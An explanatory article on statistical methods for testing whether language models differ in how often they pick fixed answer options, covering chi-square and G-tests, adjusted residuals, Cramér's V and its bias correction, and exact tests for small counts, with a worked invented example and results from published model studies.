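# Testing Whether Language Models Differ in the Choices They Make: Chi-Square Tests, Spearman Correlation and Comparisons of Several Models

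## What data do these tests compare?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Two models can also differ in how often they give each answer. To study such differences on questions of values or judgement, researchers present the same situation to each model many times, offer a fixed set of answers, and count how often the model chooses each one. They then assess whether the counts differ by more than chance would produce. Researchers often use the chi-square test, which Karl Pearson published in 1900, to compare the counts, and Spearman's rank correlation to compare how two models rank the answers from most to least frequent.

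A scenario is a situation put to the models, which researchers may word as several prompts. An option is one of the fixed answers, and a repeat is a new answer from the same model to the same prompt. A count table has one row for each model and one column for each option, and each cell holds the number of times the model chose that option. Published count tables are usually small. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) sorts four models' responses to news headlines into negative, neutral and positive, which makes a table of four rows and three columns. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) has eight models and four possible outcomes of a scam conversation, with a separate table for each language and role.

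### An invented example

Suppose an AI assistant handles a small firm's email and notices that a supplier has underbilled the firm. It can tell the supplier (option 1), ask the owner what to do (option 2) or pay the bill as it stands (option 3). A researcher collects 50 answers from each of three models. The counts are invented, so the figures calculated from them don't come from any published study.

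| | Option 1: tell the supplier | Option 2: ask the owner | Option 3: pay as billed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 (60%) | 12 (24%) | 8 (16%) | 50 |
| Model B | 20 (40%) | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 50 |
| Model C | 16 (32%) | 18 (36%) | 16 (32%) | 50 |

Model A ranks option 1 first, option 2 second and option 3 third. Model B has options 1 and 2 tied for first place and option 3 last. Model C has option 2 first, with options 1 and 3 tied behind it. Small changes in the answers can alter these rankings. If one of Model B's answers had been option 1 instead of option 2, its ranking would match Model A's.

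We can call such a row the model's preference, meaning only a recurring pattern of choice, with no claim about wishes, feelings or any other inner state. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) likewise describes a model as behaving *as if* its choices came from preference orderings, without implying anything about the mechanism. The pattern need not amount to one consistent ordering. In that paper's data, the open model gpt-oss-20b, asked whom a runaway car should hit, picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

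### From raw answers to counts

The table is compiled from a log with one line per answer that records the model, the prompt, the order of the options, the number of the repeat, the full text of the reply, and the option that the researcher took the reply to mean. The researcher fills the table by counting the options in that last entry, after making the decisions that can change the result.

Researchers must decide whether to let a model give a neutral answer. In a forced choice, the model has to pick one of the options, often by giving a single letter. This makes the answers easy to count but can make a model look more decided than it is. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values and also allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". On abstract questions, these neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of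 each model's replies. The researchers left them out of their rankings, and the format then had a large effect on the results. For Llama 3.1 405B, the Spearman correlation between the values it endorsed in the abstract and those it favoured in concrete dilemmas was about 0.2 when both formats forced a choice (1 would mean identical rankings, -1 reversed ones). It rose to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

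Free-text replies don't restrict the model to fixed options, but a person or a program has to classify them. Mahajan and colleagues had a second language model sort the replies. A simple program that looks for a letter needs less computation but is riskier. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that it can extract an "A" or a "B" from a reply that declines to choose.

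A third approach is to ask the model for percentages. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models state probabilities for which of 300 listed airports a traveller would fly to. Such percentages can be worth studying, but they do not belong in a count table. A model that writes "60%" once has given one answer, and a chi-square test would wrongly treat it as 60 answers out of 100.

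**Option order.** Models sometimes favour a position or a letter regardless of the text attached to it. The standard remedy is to present the options in both orders (or, with three options, in rotation) and pool the answers. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran ten trials in each order and merged them into one win rate. Pooling keeps a position habit from being mistaken for a preference, but it can make the habit look like indifference. On one dilemma in the study by Won and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under each order, so its pooled answers were split evenly between the two sides, as a balanced model's would be.

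They check whether the most frequent letter in each scenario stays the same when the options swap places. The letter stayed the same in 11 of 18 dilemmas for Opus and in all 18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whereas for an indifferent model this would happen in about a third by chance. The check requires a log of the order of the options. Model C's row in the example, 16, 18 and 16, is close to what a model would produce if it always answered "A" while the researcher rotated the options. The example assumes that the researcher checked for this and found no such pattern.

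**Refusals.** Models sometimes refuse to choose. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that they refuse more often when the prompt does not force an answer, with rates from about 40% to 74% for five older open models on a task about offensive language. The refusal rate also depends on the model and on how the researcher accesses it. Won and colleagues found that Opus refused 74 of 720 forced choices through Anthropic's plain API but none through a subscription command-line client.

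Researchers often drop such replies, so the results show what a model chooses when it answers, rather than how it responds to the scenario overall. Suppose Model A had refused ten times on top of its 50 usable answers. Option 1 would still have 60% of the usable answers, but only 50% of all 60 attempts, and the lead over Model B would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10. Dropping replies is most likely to mislead when models refuse at different rates, as they did in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). One analysis there excluded no replies from GPT-4o, 2.4% from Gemini, and 9.1% or 16.7% from Claude, depending on the rival model in the question. Repeating the analysis with the evasive replies included is the right check, and the effect remained.

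Researchers can instead treat refusal as an outcome. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) codes every reply as usable or not and tests whether this changes between Chinese and English. In a count table, refusals can have their own column. Including refusals is usually the better default for comparing models, because a model that declines where another answers has behaved differently. However, a nearly empty column brings the problems of small counts.

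**Repeats and prompts.** Fifty answers per model can be 50 repeats of one prompt or ten repeats of each of five wordings. The count table looks the same either way, but repeats of one prompt show only how the model answers that prompt. Chawla and colleagues showed their models every pair of items in four wordings and both orders, and sampled several answers under each of the eight conditions. More repeats don't always add information, because the tests assume independent answers and repeats may be near copies of one another.

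Huang and colleagues compared the effects of prompt wording and choice of model on stated distributions. They measured the distance between distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Swapping one size of Llama for another gave a divergence of 0.36 to 0.50, while changing details in the prompt, such as the traveller's age, gave 0.13 to 0.33. They conclude that the model matters more, but for the two largest Llama models the margin over the strongest prompt effects was within the uncertainty.

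### Three questions about one table

Do the models choose with different probabilities? The chi-square test addresses this. It takes the whole table and yields a p-value, explained below.

The simplest measure of the size of a difference is the gap between two models' shares, such as the 20 percentage points between Models A and B on option 1. Cramér's V summarizes the whole table in one number, from 0 for no association between model and choice to 1 for a complete association. A p-value does not measure the size of the difference.

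Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two models rank the options, and its result can differ from those of the other two comparisons. Suppose one model chooses three options 45, 3 and 2 times, and another chooses them 18, 17 and 15 times. Their rankings are identical, but the first model chooses option 1 in 90% of its answers and the second in 36%. If the counts are instead 18, 17 and 15 for one model and 15, 17 and 18 for the other, the rankings are exactly reversed, but no option's share differs by more than 6 percentage points, a gap that chance often produces in samples of 50. A researcher who reports that two models "agree" therefore needs to say which kind of agreement they mean.

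### The vocabulary of significance testing

A test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. In the example, the null hypothesis is that all three models choose option 1 with the same probability, and likewise for options 2 and 3, so the rows differ only by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test hold.

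People very often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors, even among statisticians and teachers of methodology.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value indicates a conflict between the data and the whole set of assumptions behind a test, without showing which assumption is wrong. This matters when comparing language models because the software used to reach a model can also affect its choices. When Won and colleagues moved the same Opus model from the command-line client to the plain interface, its choice shares shifted by 0.31 on average, and the majority choice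 changed in four of 18 dilemmas. A table with one row for each interface could easily produce a tiny p-value even though both rows came from the same model. If a study reaches each company's models through a different client, a difference between clients can be mistaken for a difference between models.

Before seeing the data, researchers choose a significance level, often 0.05 by convention. They call a result significant if its p-value is at or below that level. A significant result is a false positive if the null hypothesis is true. If the test's assumptions hold, a level of 0.05 produces false positives in at most about 5% of tests of true null hypotheses in the long run. This does not mean that a given significant result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

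Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that the test will give a significant result if there is a real difference of a stated size. A study with low power will often miss real differences, so a large p-value does not show that two models choose alike.

A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well under the assumptions. For a share *p* from *n* independent answers, a common approximation to the 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Model A's 60% for option 1 then has an interval from about 46% to 74%, and Model B's 40% has one from about 26% to 54%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 1 to 39 points and just excludes zero. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the models might well not differ, an inference that Greenland and colleagues list among their 25 misinterpretations.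 Even the interval for the difference overstates the evidence for a difference if the researcher singled out option 1 because its gap looked largest. The "95%" means that, over many studies with sound assumptions, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, not how strong the evidence for it is. Suppose one model chooses an option in 26 of 50 answers and another chooses it in 24 of 50. The gap is 4 percentage points, and a chi-square test comparing how often each model did and did not choose the option gives a p-value of about 0.69. With 2,600 and 2,400 out of 5,000, the gap is still 4 percentage points, but the p-value is below 0.0001. Researchers can collect many answers from language models at little cost, so they can make almost any real difference statistically significant, but collecting more answers won't determine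 whether a gap of 4 percentage points matters.

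## How does a chi-square test show whether models choose differently?

A chi-square test compares the observed counts with the counts we would expect if all the models chose with the same probabilities. In the invented example, the models chose option 1 in 66 of their 150 answers, option 2 in 50 and option 3 in 34. Under the null hypothesis, these pooled answers give the best estimate of the shared probabilities: 44%, 33.3% and 22.7%. Each model gave 50 answers, so on average it would choose option 1 in 22 of them, option 2 in 16.67 and option 3 in 11.33. The rule for any cell is

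expected count = row total × column total ÷ grand total

For Model A and option 1, the expected count is 50 × 66 ÷ 150 = 22. Expected counts are averages, so they need not be whole numbers. The three rows have the same expected counts only because each model gave 50 answers. A model with 100 answers would have expected counts twice as large as the others', and the test would still work.

Model A chose option 1 in 30 answers, 8 more than expected. Pearson's statistic combines such gaps from all the cells. For each cell, the researcher subtracts the expected count *E* from the observed count *O*, squares the result and divides by *E*. The statistic is the sum of these contributions:

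χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling out. Dividing by *E* allows for the fact that larger counts vary more by chance, so that a gap of 8 is more surprising when the expected count is 10 than when it is 100. The contribution of Model A's first cell is 8² ÷ 22 = 2.91, and the whole table looks like this:

| Contribution to χ² | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
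|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.91 | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Model C | 1.64 | 0.11 | 1.92 |

Before rounding, the nine contributions add up to 9.87.

Whether 9.87 is large depends on the size of the table, because a larger table has more cells where chance can produce gaps between observed and expected counts. The degrees of freedom are the number of cells that could be filled in freely once the row and column totals are fixed. A table with *r* rows and *k* columns has (*r* − 1)(*k* − 1) of them, so the example has 2 × 2 = 4, and subtraction determines the other five cells. The statistic approximately follows the chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom if the null hypothesis is true, the answers are independent and the expected counts are not too small. The lowest expected count here is 11.33, well above the usual minimum of 5. Under these conditions, the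 statistic averages 4 and exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time. The observed 9.87 is slightly above that, with a p-value of about 0.043.

The result is barely significant at the 0.05 level. If one of Model A's answers had been option 3 instead of option 1, the statistic would have been 8.63 and the p-value 0.071. A significant result also doesn't show which models differ or on which options. The test ignores the order of the rows and columns, so with categories such as negative, neutral and positive, it treats a shift from negative to neutral the same as a shift from negative to positive.

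Some researchers use the G-test instead. It has the same expected counts and degrees of freedom but measures the gaps with logarithms:

*G* = 2 Σ *O* × ln(*O* / *E*)

In the example, *G* is 9.74, with a p-value of about 0.045. The G-test and the chi-square test usually lead to the same conclusion when the samples are reasonably large. Their results can differ when some observed counts are far from the expected ones, which is most likely in small samples.

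### Fixed shares and estimated shares

The calculation above is a test of homogeneity, though software often labels it a test of independence. It treats each row as a sample and pools the rows to get the expected shares. A goodness-of-fit test instead compares a single row with shares that the researcher fixed before seeing the data, usually equal shares. Here, equal shares would give each option 16.67 of a model's 50 answers. The formula for the statistic is the same, but a row of *k* options has *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, so the three options here give 2 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 5.99.

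Testing each model against equal choice gives a chi-square statistic of 16.48 for Model A (p ≈ 0.0003), 4.00 for Model B (p = 0.14) and 0.16 for Model C (p = 0.92). Model C's answers therefore fit equal choice very well, though they would fit the position habit described earlier just as well. These separate tests don't show whether the models differ from each other. Model A departs significantly from equal choice and Model B does not, yet a test of homogeneity on those two rows alone finds no significant difference between them (p = 0.12).

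The distinction becomes harder when researchers compare a model with people. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, tested whether four models could reproduce the answers of 561 people in the UK to a survey about home heating. The survey had three experiments. In the first, respondents chose six times between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and an air-source heat pump, with different costs and emissions each time. The researchers asked each model to make the sixth choice in the place of each respondent. Depending on the version of the prompt, the model also received the respondent's first five choices, personal details or stated attitudes. When DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, had the five earlier choices, the counts were as follows:

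| | Gas boiler | Hydrogen-ready boiler | Heat pump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 173 | 194 | 194 | 561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 121 | 199 | 241 | 561 |

A test of homogeneity on the survey's and the model's counts gives a statistic of 14.34, the figure Wang and colleagues published. A goodness-of-fit test on the model's row, which treats the survey's shares as exact, gives 27.15. Both are significant, but the second is almost twice the first because it ignores the chance variation in the survey. Another 561 people would have given somewhat different answers, and a goodness-of-fit test would attribute all of that variation to the model.

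Treating a survey sample as fixed can easily change the conclusion. With samples of equal size, a homogeneity statistic of 4, well below the threshold, would become a goodness-of-fit statistic of about 8. If a model and a population chose among three options with the same probabilities, a researcher who treated an equally large survey as fixed would find a significant difference about 22% of the time instead of 5%. The error shrinks as the human sample grows relative to the model's, and it disappears if the human shares come from the entire population of interest.

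The test of homogeneity does not fit this design perfectly either. It assumes that the two rows are independent samples, but each of the model's answers stands in for a particular respondent's. In this experiment, DeepSeek-R1 matched the respondent's actual choice in 71% of cases. When paired answers tend to agree like this, a change in the sample of respondents shifts both rows together, so the ordinary test understates the evidence for a difference. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing when there are two options, and its extensions do so when there are more.

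Wang and colleagues conclude that all the simulated distributions differ significantly from the survey because the average statistic over the three experiments exceeds 5.99 for every model and prompt. But the threshold of 5.99 applies to a single test, and four of the 129 individual statistics in their appendix fall below it. One of these is DeepSeek-R1's result in the third experiment, which was about who should own the heating system. The prompt included all the personal information but left out the explanations of the options. The model's counts were 229, 185 and 147, against 253, 167 and 141 in the survey, which gives a statistic of 2.24. This difference is not significant, though that does not establish that the model reproduced the population's choices.

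### Which cells drive the result?

Each option's contribution to the chi-square statistic gives a first indication of where a difference lies. When GPT-3.5 received only a description of the property and the options, it never chose the gas boiler, which 173 respondents had chosen. The gas boiler contributed 173 of the total statistic of 210.69 for that comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may push models toward socially desirable answers, in this case the greener ones.

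Most cases are less obvious, and contributions have no direction and no natural scale. An adjusted residual has both. It divides the gap between the observed and expected counts by the gap's standard error, its typical size under the null hypothesis:

adjusted residual = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E* × (1 − row total/*n*) × (1 − column total/*n*))

Here *n* is the grand total. For Model A and option 1, the calculation is 8 / √(22 × 0.667 × 0.56) = 2.79. The two factors in brackets are needed because the expected counts come from the same data as the observed counts, which brings the expected and observed counts closer together.

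| Adjusted residual | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.79 | −1.71 | −1.38 |
| Model B | −0.70 | 1.22 | −0.55 |
| Model C | −2.09 | 0.49 | 1.93 |

If the null hypothesis is true, an adjusted residual roughly follows the standard normal distribution, so each cell's residual has about a 5% chance of falling outside ±1.96. Model A's high count for option 1 is the most unusual in the table, followed by Model C's low count for the same option. Model B's choices are close to the pooled shares for every option.

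Checking nine cells, though, makes it more likely that at least one residual will be large by chance. Sharpe (2015), in *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant*, cites a rule of thumb that residuals beyond about 2 deserve attention in a small table and beyond about 3 in a large one. He also describes a stricter approach, dividing the significance level by the number of cells, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.77 for nine cells. Model A's residual of 2.79 is just above that cut-off in size, while Model C's −2.09 is below it. Sharpe adds that the adjustment is arguably unnecessary if the residuals are only used to find cells that might be interesting.

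Either approach is better than picking out the most striking percentage. Sharpe describes a medical study of 553 patients in three groups, in which the researchers attributed a significant result to the high share of commercially insured patients in one group, 61%. That group had only 33 patients, and the cell's adjusted residual was 1.9, while five other cells had residuals beyond 2. Researchers often don't look for the source of a significant result. Sharpe found 34 chi-square tests with more than one degree of freedom in 13 recent psychology articles, and in almost every case the researchers did no follow-up analysis.

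Sharpe calls the simpler quantity (*O* − *E*) / √*E*, whose squares add up to χ², the "standardized" or Pearson residual, but some textbooks use "standardized residual" for the adjusted version. This can cause confusion when comparing software. For Model A and option 1, the simpler residual is only 1.71, so a researcher who applied the cut-off of 2 to it would miss the most unusual cell in the table.

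### How large is the difference?

The chi-square statistic is not an effect size, because it grows with the number of answers. If every count in a table doubles, the shares stay the same but the statistic doubles too. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of measures for tables with two rows and two columns, removes this dependence by dividing the statistic by the number of observations and taking the square root. For such tables the result is Cramér's V. The general formula also adjusts for the size of the table:

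V = √(χ² / (*n* × min(*r* − 1, *k* − 1)))

The term min(*r* − 1, *k* − 1) is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Dividing by it makes the maximum of V equal to 1 for a table of any shape. In the example, V is √(9.87 / (150 × 2)) = 0.18. For the earlier pair of models that chose an option 26 and 24 times out of 50, V is 0.04, the same as the gap between their shares. The two are equal only when both models give the same number of answers and choose the option half the time on average. If the option is chosen more or less often than that, the same gap produces a larger V.

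V makes the heating survey's published statistics easier to interpret. It is 0.11 for the DeepSeek-R1 comparison, which has a chi-square statistic of 14.34, and 0.43 for GPT-3.5's avoidance of the gas boiler.

V is biased upward. Even models with identical probabilities almost never produce identical counts, so their V is nearly always above zero. Three identical models with 50 answers each and three options would have an average V of about 0.11, so the observed 0.18 is less impressive than it looks. *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s* (Bergsma, 2013) presents a correction that outperforms the usual estimate in simulations of tables larger than two by two. The advantage is greatest for large tables and small samples. In two-by-two tables, the two estimates perform about equally well.

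The correction starts from χ²/*n*, which is 0.0658 in the example, and subtracts the average value that this quantity would have if the models did not differ:

(*r* − 1)(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1) = 4 / 149 = 0.0268

The remainder is 0.0389. (If it were negative, the researcher would replace it with zero.) The correction also makes the numbers of rows and columns slightly smaller:

*r*′ = *r* − (*r* − 1)² / (*n* − 1) and *k*′ = *k* − (*k* − 1)² / (*n* − 1)

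Here *r*′ and *k*′ are both 2.973. The corrected V is the square root of the remainder divided by the smaller of *r*′ − 1 and *k*′ − 1, which gives √(0.0389 / 1.973) = 0.14.

The next table keeps the three models' shares exactly as they are in the example and changes only the number of answers.

| Answers per model | χ² | p-value | V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.93 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
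| 50 | 9.87 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 19.73 | 0.0006 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 98.66 | below 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The corrected V rises towards the uncorrected value as the sample grows, because the same gaps are less likely to be due to chance in a larger sample. If someone entered the models' percentages instead of their counts, the test would treat a study with 50 answers per model as if it had 100.

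### When is a difference small?

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, May 2026) shows how far significance and effect size can diverge. In the study, three copies of a model answered a problem and then reconsidered their answers over several rounds of debate. At each step, a copy could keep a correct answer, keep a wrong one, replace a wrong answer with the correct one, or switch to a wrong answer. The researchers counted these four outcomes and compared models two at a time. Each comparison gives a table with two rows and four columns, the same kind used for preferences, although these outcomes are not preferences.

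| Models compared | χ² | Corrected V | Answers changed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard math | 609.4 | 0.182 | 9.15% and 1.26% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, graduate-level questions | 398.5 | 0.170 | 8.39% and 1.72% |
| GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, hard math | 305.4 | 0.127 | 9.15% and 3.12% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, hard math | 184.6 | 0.099 | 9.15% and 13.35% |
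| Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, hard math | 84.4 | 0.066 | 1.26% and 3.12% |

All five p-values are below 0.0001. The paper presents these results as differences between providers, although the third and fourth rows each compare two OpenAI models. The other three rows compare models from different companies and have V between 0.07 and 0.18.

The reported chi-square statistics and values of V imply that each comparison used roughly 13,700 to 18,700 steps. At the upper end of that range, even a V of 0.02 would be significant, so the tiny p-values show little more than that the models are not identical. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the steps come from repeated attempts at the same problems (262 in the math set) and are not independent. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge this clustering and describe their chi-square results as descriptive.

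The paper labels a V below 0.1 negligible, from 0.1 to 0.3 small, from 0.3 to 0.5 medium and above that large. The difference between GPT-4.1 and Gemini in the first row is therefore small, yet GPT-4.1 changed its answer about seven times as often, and that contrast is one of the paper's main findings. The difference between Gemini and gpt-oss-120b is negligible, though gpt-oss-120b changed its answers about two and a half times as often. V is low in both comparisons because all three models usually kept their answers, so most steps look alike. The ratio of how often the models changed their answers may be more informative for someone who wants to know how often a model will reconsider.

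The corrected V is zero whenever the chi-square statistic is about as large as its degrees of freedom or smaller, so a value of zero does not mean that the two distributions were identical. The same paper compares Gemini's behavior in debate with its behavior when a single copy reviews its own work. On the math problems, the statistic was 2.5 with 3 degrees of freedom, so the corrected V was 0.000.

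The cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed them in 1988 for a related measure, *w*, equal to √(χ²/*n*). V equals *w* in tables with only two rows or two columns but is smaller than *w* in larger tables, which makes the same cut-offs harder to reach. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in stories written by language models, therefore divides Cohen's medium value of 0.3 by the square root of min(*r* − 1, *k* − 1). For a table with three rows and three columns, this lowers the threshold for a medium effect to 0.21.

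*GEMCo* (2026) compares two collections of counselling conversations and divides the cut-offs for V by the square root of *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of categories, even though its tables have only two rows. With nine categories, a V of about 0.18 is already large, but it would be small on the scale in *Detection Without Correction*. *GEMCo* describes its convention as deliberately stricter. This makes sense because the paper aims to show that one collection can stand in for the other, and lower cut-offs make a difference harder to dismiss. Neither label is wrong, since the conventions serve different purposes, but a reader who sees only "small" or "large" cannot tell which convention was used.

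In the invented example, V is below medium under all three conventions, with or without the bias correction. But Model A told the supplier about the error in 60% of its answers, and Model C did so in 32%. A firm deciding which model should handle its email would learn more from those two percentages than from the effect-size label.

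## What should be done when counts are small?

The p-values in the previous section came from a smooth curve that only approximates the distribution of the chi-square statistic. The approximation can be inaccurate when there are only a few answers from each model, or when the models rarely choose one of the options.

Suppose a researcher puts a scenario with two options to two models, five times each. Model A chooses option 1 every time and Model B chooses it once. (These counts are also invented, and separate from the 150 answers in the main example.)

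| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In each row, the expected counts are 3 for option 1 and 2 for option 2. There are 210 ways to distribute the six choices of option 1 among the ten answers, and all are equally likely if the models do not differ. They produce only three values of χ²:

| Model A's choices of option 1 | χ² | Number of ways | Probability |
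|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 47.6% |
| 2 or 4 | 1.67 | 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 or 5 | 6.67 | 10 | 4.8% |

The chi-square curve instead spreads probability smoothly over all positive values. It puts 0.98% of the probability above 6.67, about a fifth of the true probability. With hundreds of answers, the statistic can take so many values that the jumps between them hardly matter.

Frank Yates illustrated the problem with coin tosses in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test* (1934). The chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses is 5.5%, but the normal curve used to approximate it gives 2.9%. On a bar chart of the possible results, the bar for eight heads runs from 7.5 to 8.5, so a calculation that starts at 8 leaves out half the bar. Starting at 7.5 gives 5.7%. This half-unit shift is Yates's continuity correction. It helps less when the distribution is lopsided. For 20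 draws with a one-in-four chance of success, the corrected curve gives 3.5% both for one success or fewer and for nine or more, but the true probabilities are 2.4% and 4.1%.

### Cochran's rule

The usual rule for when the chi-square curve is safe to use comes from two papers William Cochran published in the 1950s. At least 80% of the expected counts should be 5 or more, and none should be below 1. Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018), in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule*, quote his original wording and his standard of accuracy, which was that when the curve gives a p-value of 0.05, the exact value should lie between 0.04 and 0.06. Cochran never explained how he arrived at the rule. The threshold of 5 is older, and Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, traces it to a textbook Ronald Fisher published in 1925.

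The rule applies to expected counts rather than observed ones. In the heating survey, GPT-3.5's observed count for the gas boiler was 0, but its expected count was 86.5, so the zero did not rule out a chi-square test.

When every model gives the same number of answers, all the cells in an option's column have the same expected count, which is the option's total divided by the number of models. With three models, each option must therefore be chosen at least 15 times in total for every expected count to reach 5. One rarer option puts its whole column below 5, which breaks the 80% condition unless the table has at least five options. The main example easily meets this condition.

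Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked the rule by calculating exact probabilities for 1.3 million sets of row and column totals that satisfy it. For tables with two rows and four or five columns, the exact probabilities stayed within Cochran's limits of 0.04 to 0.06, and for three rows and three columns they were closer still to 0.05. For two rows and three columns, some fell outside those limits, though only 73 of about a million fell outside 0.03 to 0.07. The worst cases tended to have equal or proportional totals, which give many tables the same value of χ². This matters for comparisons of models, because researchers usually collect the same number of answers from each.

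Yates considered a minimum of 5 adequate, and even conservative, for tables with more than one degree of freedom. The 1.3 million cases can't show how far a researcher could relax the rule, because all of them satisfied it.

Cochran did not intend the rule for tables with two rows and two columns. For those he recommended Fisher's exact test for fewer than 20 observations, and for 20 to 40 if any expected count was under 5. Camilli and Hopkins (1979), in *Testing for association in 2 x 2 contingency tables*, later reported that research had found a minimum of 5 unnecessarily restrictive, whereas Kroonenberg and Verbeek want at least 15. Much of this disagreement comes from a dispute about which hypothetical tables the observed table should be compared with.

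### One table, several p-values

Researchers can test the table of ten answers in at least four ways.

**Pearson's test.** Each observed count differs from its expected count by 2, so χ² = 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/3 + 4/2 = 6.67. The chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.0098.

The ***N* − 1 version** of the chi-square test, proposed by Egon Pearson, multiplies the statistic by (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the total number of answers. Here the statistic becomes 6.67 × 9/10 = 6.00, with p = 0.014. According to Kroonenberg and Verbeek, Campbell recommended this version in 2007 as more accurate when the design fixes only one set of totals.

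**Yates's correction.** Each gap shrinks from 2 to 1.5 before squaring. The statistic falls to 3.75 and the p-value rises to 0.053.

**Fisher's exact test** adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the observed totals and are no more likely than the observed table, instead of using the chi-square curve. Ten of the 210 ways to get those totals produce such tables, so p = 10/210 = 0.048.

Three of the four results are significant at the 0.05 level. Yates's correction gives a result close to that of Fisher's test because Yates designed it to approximate the exact probabilities. To see how strict each test is, suppose both models choose option 1 with probability one half. Their ten answers can then turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways.

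| Test | p-value for the observed table | Ways that give p ≤ 0.05 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.0098 | 62 | 6.1% |
| N − 1 | 0.014 | 62 | 6.1% |
| Yates's correction | 0.053 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Fisher | 0.048 | 22 | 2.1% |

Pearson's test produces slightly too many false positives. Yates's correction almost never produces one, so it also misses most real differences. All the results are sensitive to small changes in the counts. If Model A had chosen option 1 four times instead of five, Fisher's p-value would have been 0.21.

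### Should the column totals be fixed?

Fisher's test considers only tables with the observed row and column totals. A researcher fixes the row totals by deciding how many answers to collect, but does not set the column totals, such as the six of ten choices that went to option 1. Critics therefore find it artificial to treat the column totals as fixed. Doing so also leaves few possible tables and so few possible p-values. Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, gives the example of two groups of four with four successes in all. The two smallest possible one-sided p-values are 0.014 and 0.243, so a test at the 0.05 level has a false positive rate of 1.4%.

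Yates defended treating the totals as fixed with a card game. Two players deal five cards from each of two packs, and one bets that the hand from pack A has at least three more red cards than the hand from pack B. The chance of this is about 5.5%, ignoring the small effect of finite packs. If the players then learn the total number of red cards in both hands, the chance becomes 10.3% for a total of five, 8.3% for three or seven, 2.4% for four or six, and zero for any other total. A player who uses the total will beat one who relies on the average chance. Yates argued that column totals play the same role in a test, because they indicate how informative a sample can be but contain virtually no evidence about whether the groups differ.

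The false positive rate of Pearson's test depends on whether the column totals are treated as fixed. With five answers per model, the rate is 16.7% when the totals are 7 and 3, 4.8% when they are 6 and 4, and 0.8% when they are 5 and 5. Averaged over all possible totals, with each option equally likely, the rate is 6.1%, as shown in the table. Someone who accepts Yates's argument will object to the 16.7%, while someone who rejects it will consider 6.1% tolerable. Kroonenberg and Verbeek, who prefer to treat the totals as fixed, add that exact tests are rarely necessary for researchers whose designs do not fix both sets of totals.

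An unconditional exact test calculates a p-value without using the chi-square curve or treating the column totals as fixed. As Agresti describes it, the researcher assumes a shared probability of choosing option 1, calculates the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and repeats this for every possible shared probability. The largest of these chances is the p-value. For the ten answers, with χ² as the measure of extremeness, the largest chance is 22/1,024 = 0.021, which occurs when the shared probability is one half.

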